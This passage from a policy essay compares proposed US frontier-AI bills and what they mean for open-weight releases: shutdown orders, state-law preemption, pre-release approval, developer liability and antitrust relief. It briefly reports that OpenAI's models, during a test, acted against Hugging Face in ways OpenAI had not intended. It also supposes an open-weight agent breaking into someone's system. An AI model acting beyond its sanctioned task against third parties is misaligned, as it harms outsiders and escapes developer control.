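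Unless an order provided otherwise, it would apply to any version of the model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it. It would also apply to models that developers later trained substantially on its outputs, which covers distillation. The order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them, rather than everyone who has a copy of an open-weight model.

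Suppose the government issues an order a month after a company publishes its weights. The company must stop distributing the model and cannot release a fine-tuned or newly distilled version. Hugging Face might have to take down the company's own page once it knows of the order. Someone unconnected to the company who downloaded the weights earlier and runs them alone is probably not acting in concert with it, so the order does not bind that person. SB 1047 dealt with the same limit by confining the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. The FRONTIER Act instead covers a broadly defined set of models but holds only a narrowly defined group of people responsible for them.

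The power is much more effective before publication, when one order can keep the weights private. But the Secretary could act only on an *imminent* catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "present or impending". A developer could reasonably argue that an unreleased model doesn't meet that test just because an unknown person might misuse it after release.

The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for frontier-risk transparency, outside verification and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the targets. Generally applicable laws would have stayed in force, so victims could presumably still have sued for negligence. The American Innovators Network and Andreessen Horowitz had complained about a patchwork of state laws, and the bill would have given them much of what they wanted.

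Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. It also has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Preemption also had Republican opponents. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter" when Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft was under discussion. For an open-weight developer above the threshold, the revision would add federal duties without removing any state ones.

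Anthropic had been circulating its own federal bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and says it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. If he is right, the draft fits poorly with Amodei's July statement. Testing before release matters most for open weights, and it achieves little if nobody can act on a bad result.

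### Approval before release and liability

Two stronger proposals appeared around the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organisations to evaluate the model.

An approval requirement would burden open releases more than closed ones. A regulator can approve a closed model for limited use, watch what happens and withdraw approval if necessary, but it can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them. A cautious official might therefore refuse to let a developer release a model's weights while allowing the same model behind an API. That might be the right decision for some models, but it would also give companies that keep their weights private an advantage each time they applied.

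Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a similar idea in a 2025 bill. It would have barred developers from deploying a covered model, including by open-source release, unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would also have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

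Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Targeted News Service dates the release of the draft text to 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, which made the act the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

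Hashim considers SAFE the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

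| Text | Before a developer publishes weights | Can the government block release? | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, August | Voluntary review, with open models reportedly exempt | No licensing power | Not displaced |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Public report; more for large developers | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Displaced on the same subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation, without binding federal standards | Yes | Stay |
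| MONITOR Act | Approval | Yes | Stay |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government testing against federal standards | Yes | Stay |

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim's account describes a ban on open weights. The liability rule could still discourage open releases, depending on what it covers.

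The Hugging Face breach is the clearest case. OpenAI's models acted in a way OpenAI had not intended, against a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI ran the models itself, so liability would fall on the party in control. If a customer downloads an open-weight model and runs it as an agent that breaks into someone else's system, the customer chose the task, the tools and the safeguards. Holding the original developer liable would be much harsher in that case, particularly if the customer had also fine-tuned the model.

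Deliberate misuse raises a different problem. In the earlier electricity grid example, the stranger intended the damage but the developer did not. A rule limited to actions that nobody intended would leave such cases to ordinary negligence law, while one based only on the developer's intentions would cover almost every crime committed with a published model. And if victims did not have to prove carelessness, thorough testing would not protect the developer as it would have under SB 1047.

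Trahan has proposed a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Open-weight companies objected to SB 1047's liability rules more than to almost anything else in that bill, so they are likely to object to a federal version too. Closed laboratories may also object this time, since agents that act on their own are as much a problem for them as for open-weight companies.

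Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once. The delay matters more for open weights, because nobody could recall a model published before the standards took effect. None of the bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

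### Antitrust relief in exchange for open releases

These texts all concern when the government should hold back a release. The Manhattan Institute's October brief on Chinese open models is instead motivated by the worry that American laboratories release too little. It proposes giving them antitrust relief in return for publishing models on a schedule.

Each laboratory fears distillation and lower prices if it releases its model's weights, and also worries that a rival will withhold its own. A common release schedule could ease that last worry, but competitors who agree on when to release products risk an antitrust case, so they might value legal relief. The releases would give American companies that now rely on Chinese models a domestic alternative without any bans.

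A drawback of weaker antitrust enforcement is that the largest laboratories would be freer to coordinate. Zuckerberg and the signatories of the July letter defend open weights partly as a way to keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and such coordination could undo some of that benefit. If the laboratories agreed on how old a model must be before release, they might choose an age at which it no longer threatened their sales.

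A release schedule also has to account for the possibility that a model will still be dangerous on the planned date. By then the world may be better prepared for it, and other models may already offer the same abilities, but the delay alone does not make the model safe. A workable version would make each release conditional on a test near the planned date. Someone would then have to decide what result was good enough to pass, and the laboratories would have a financial reason to want their models to fail.
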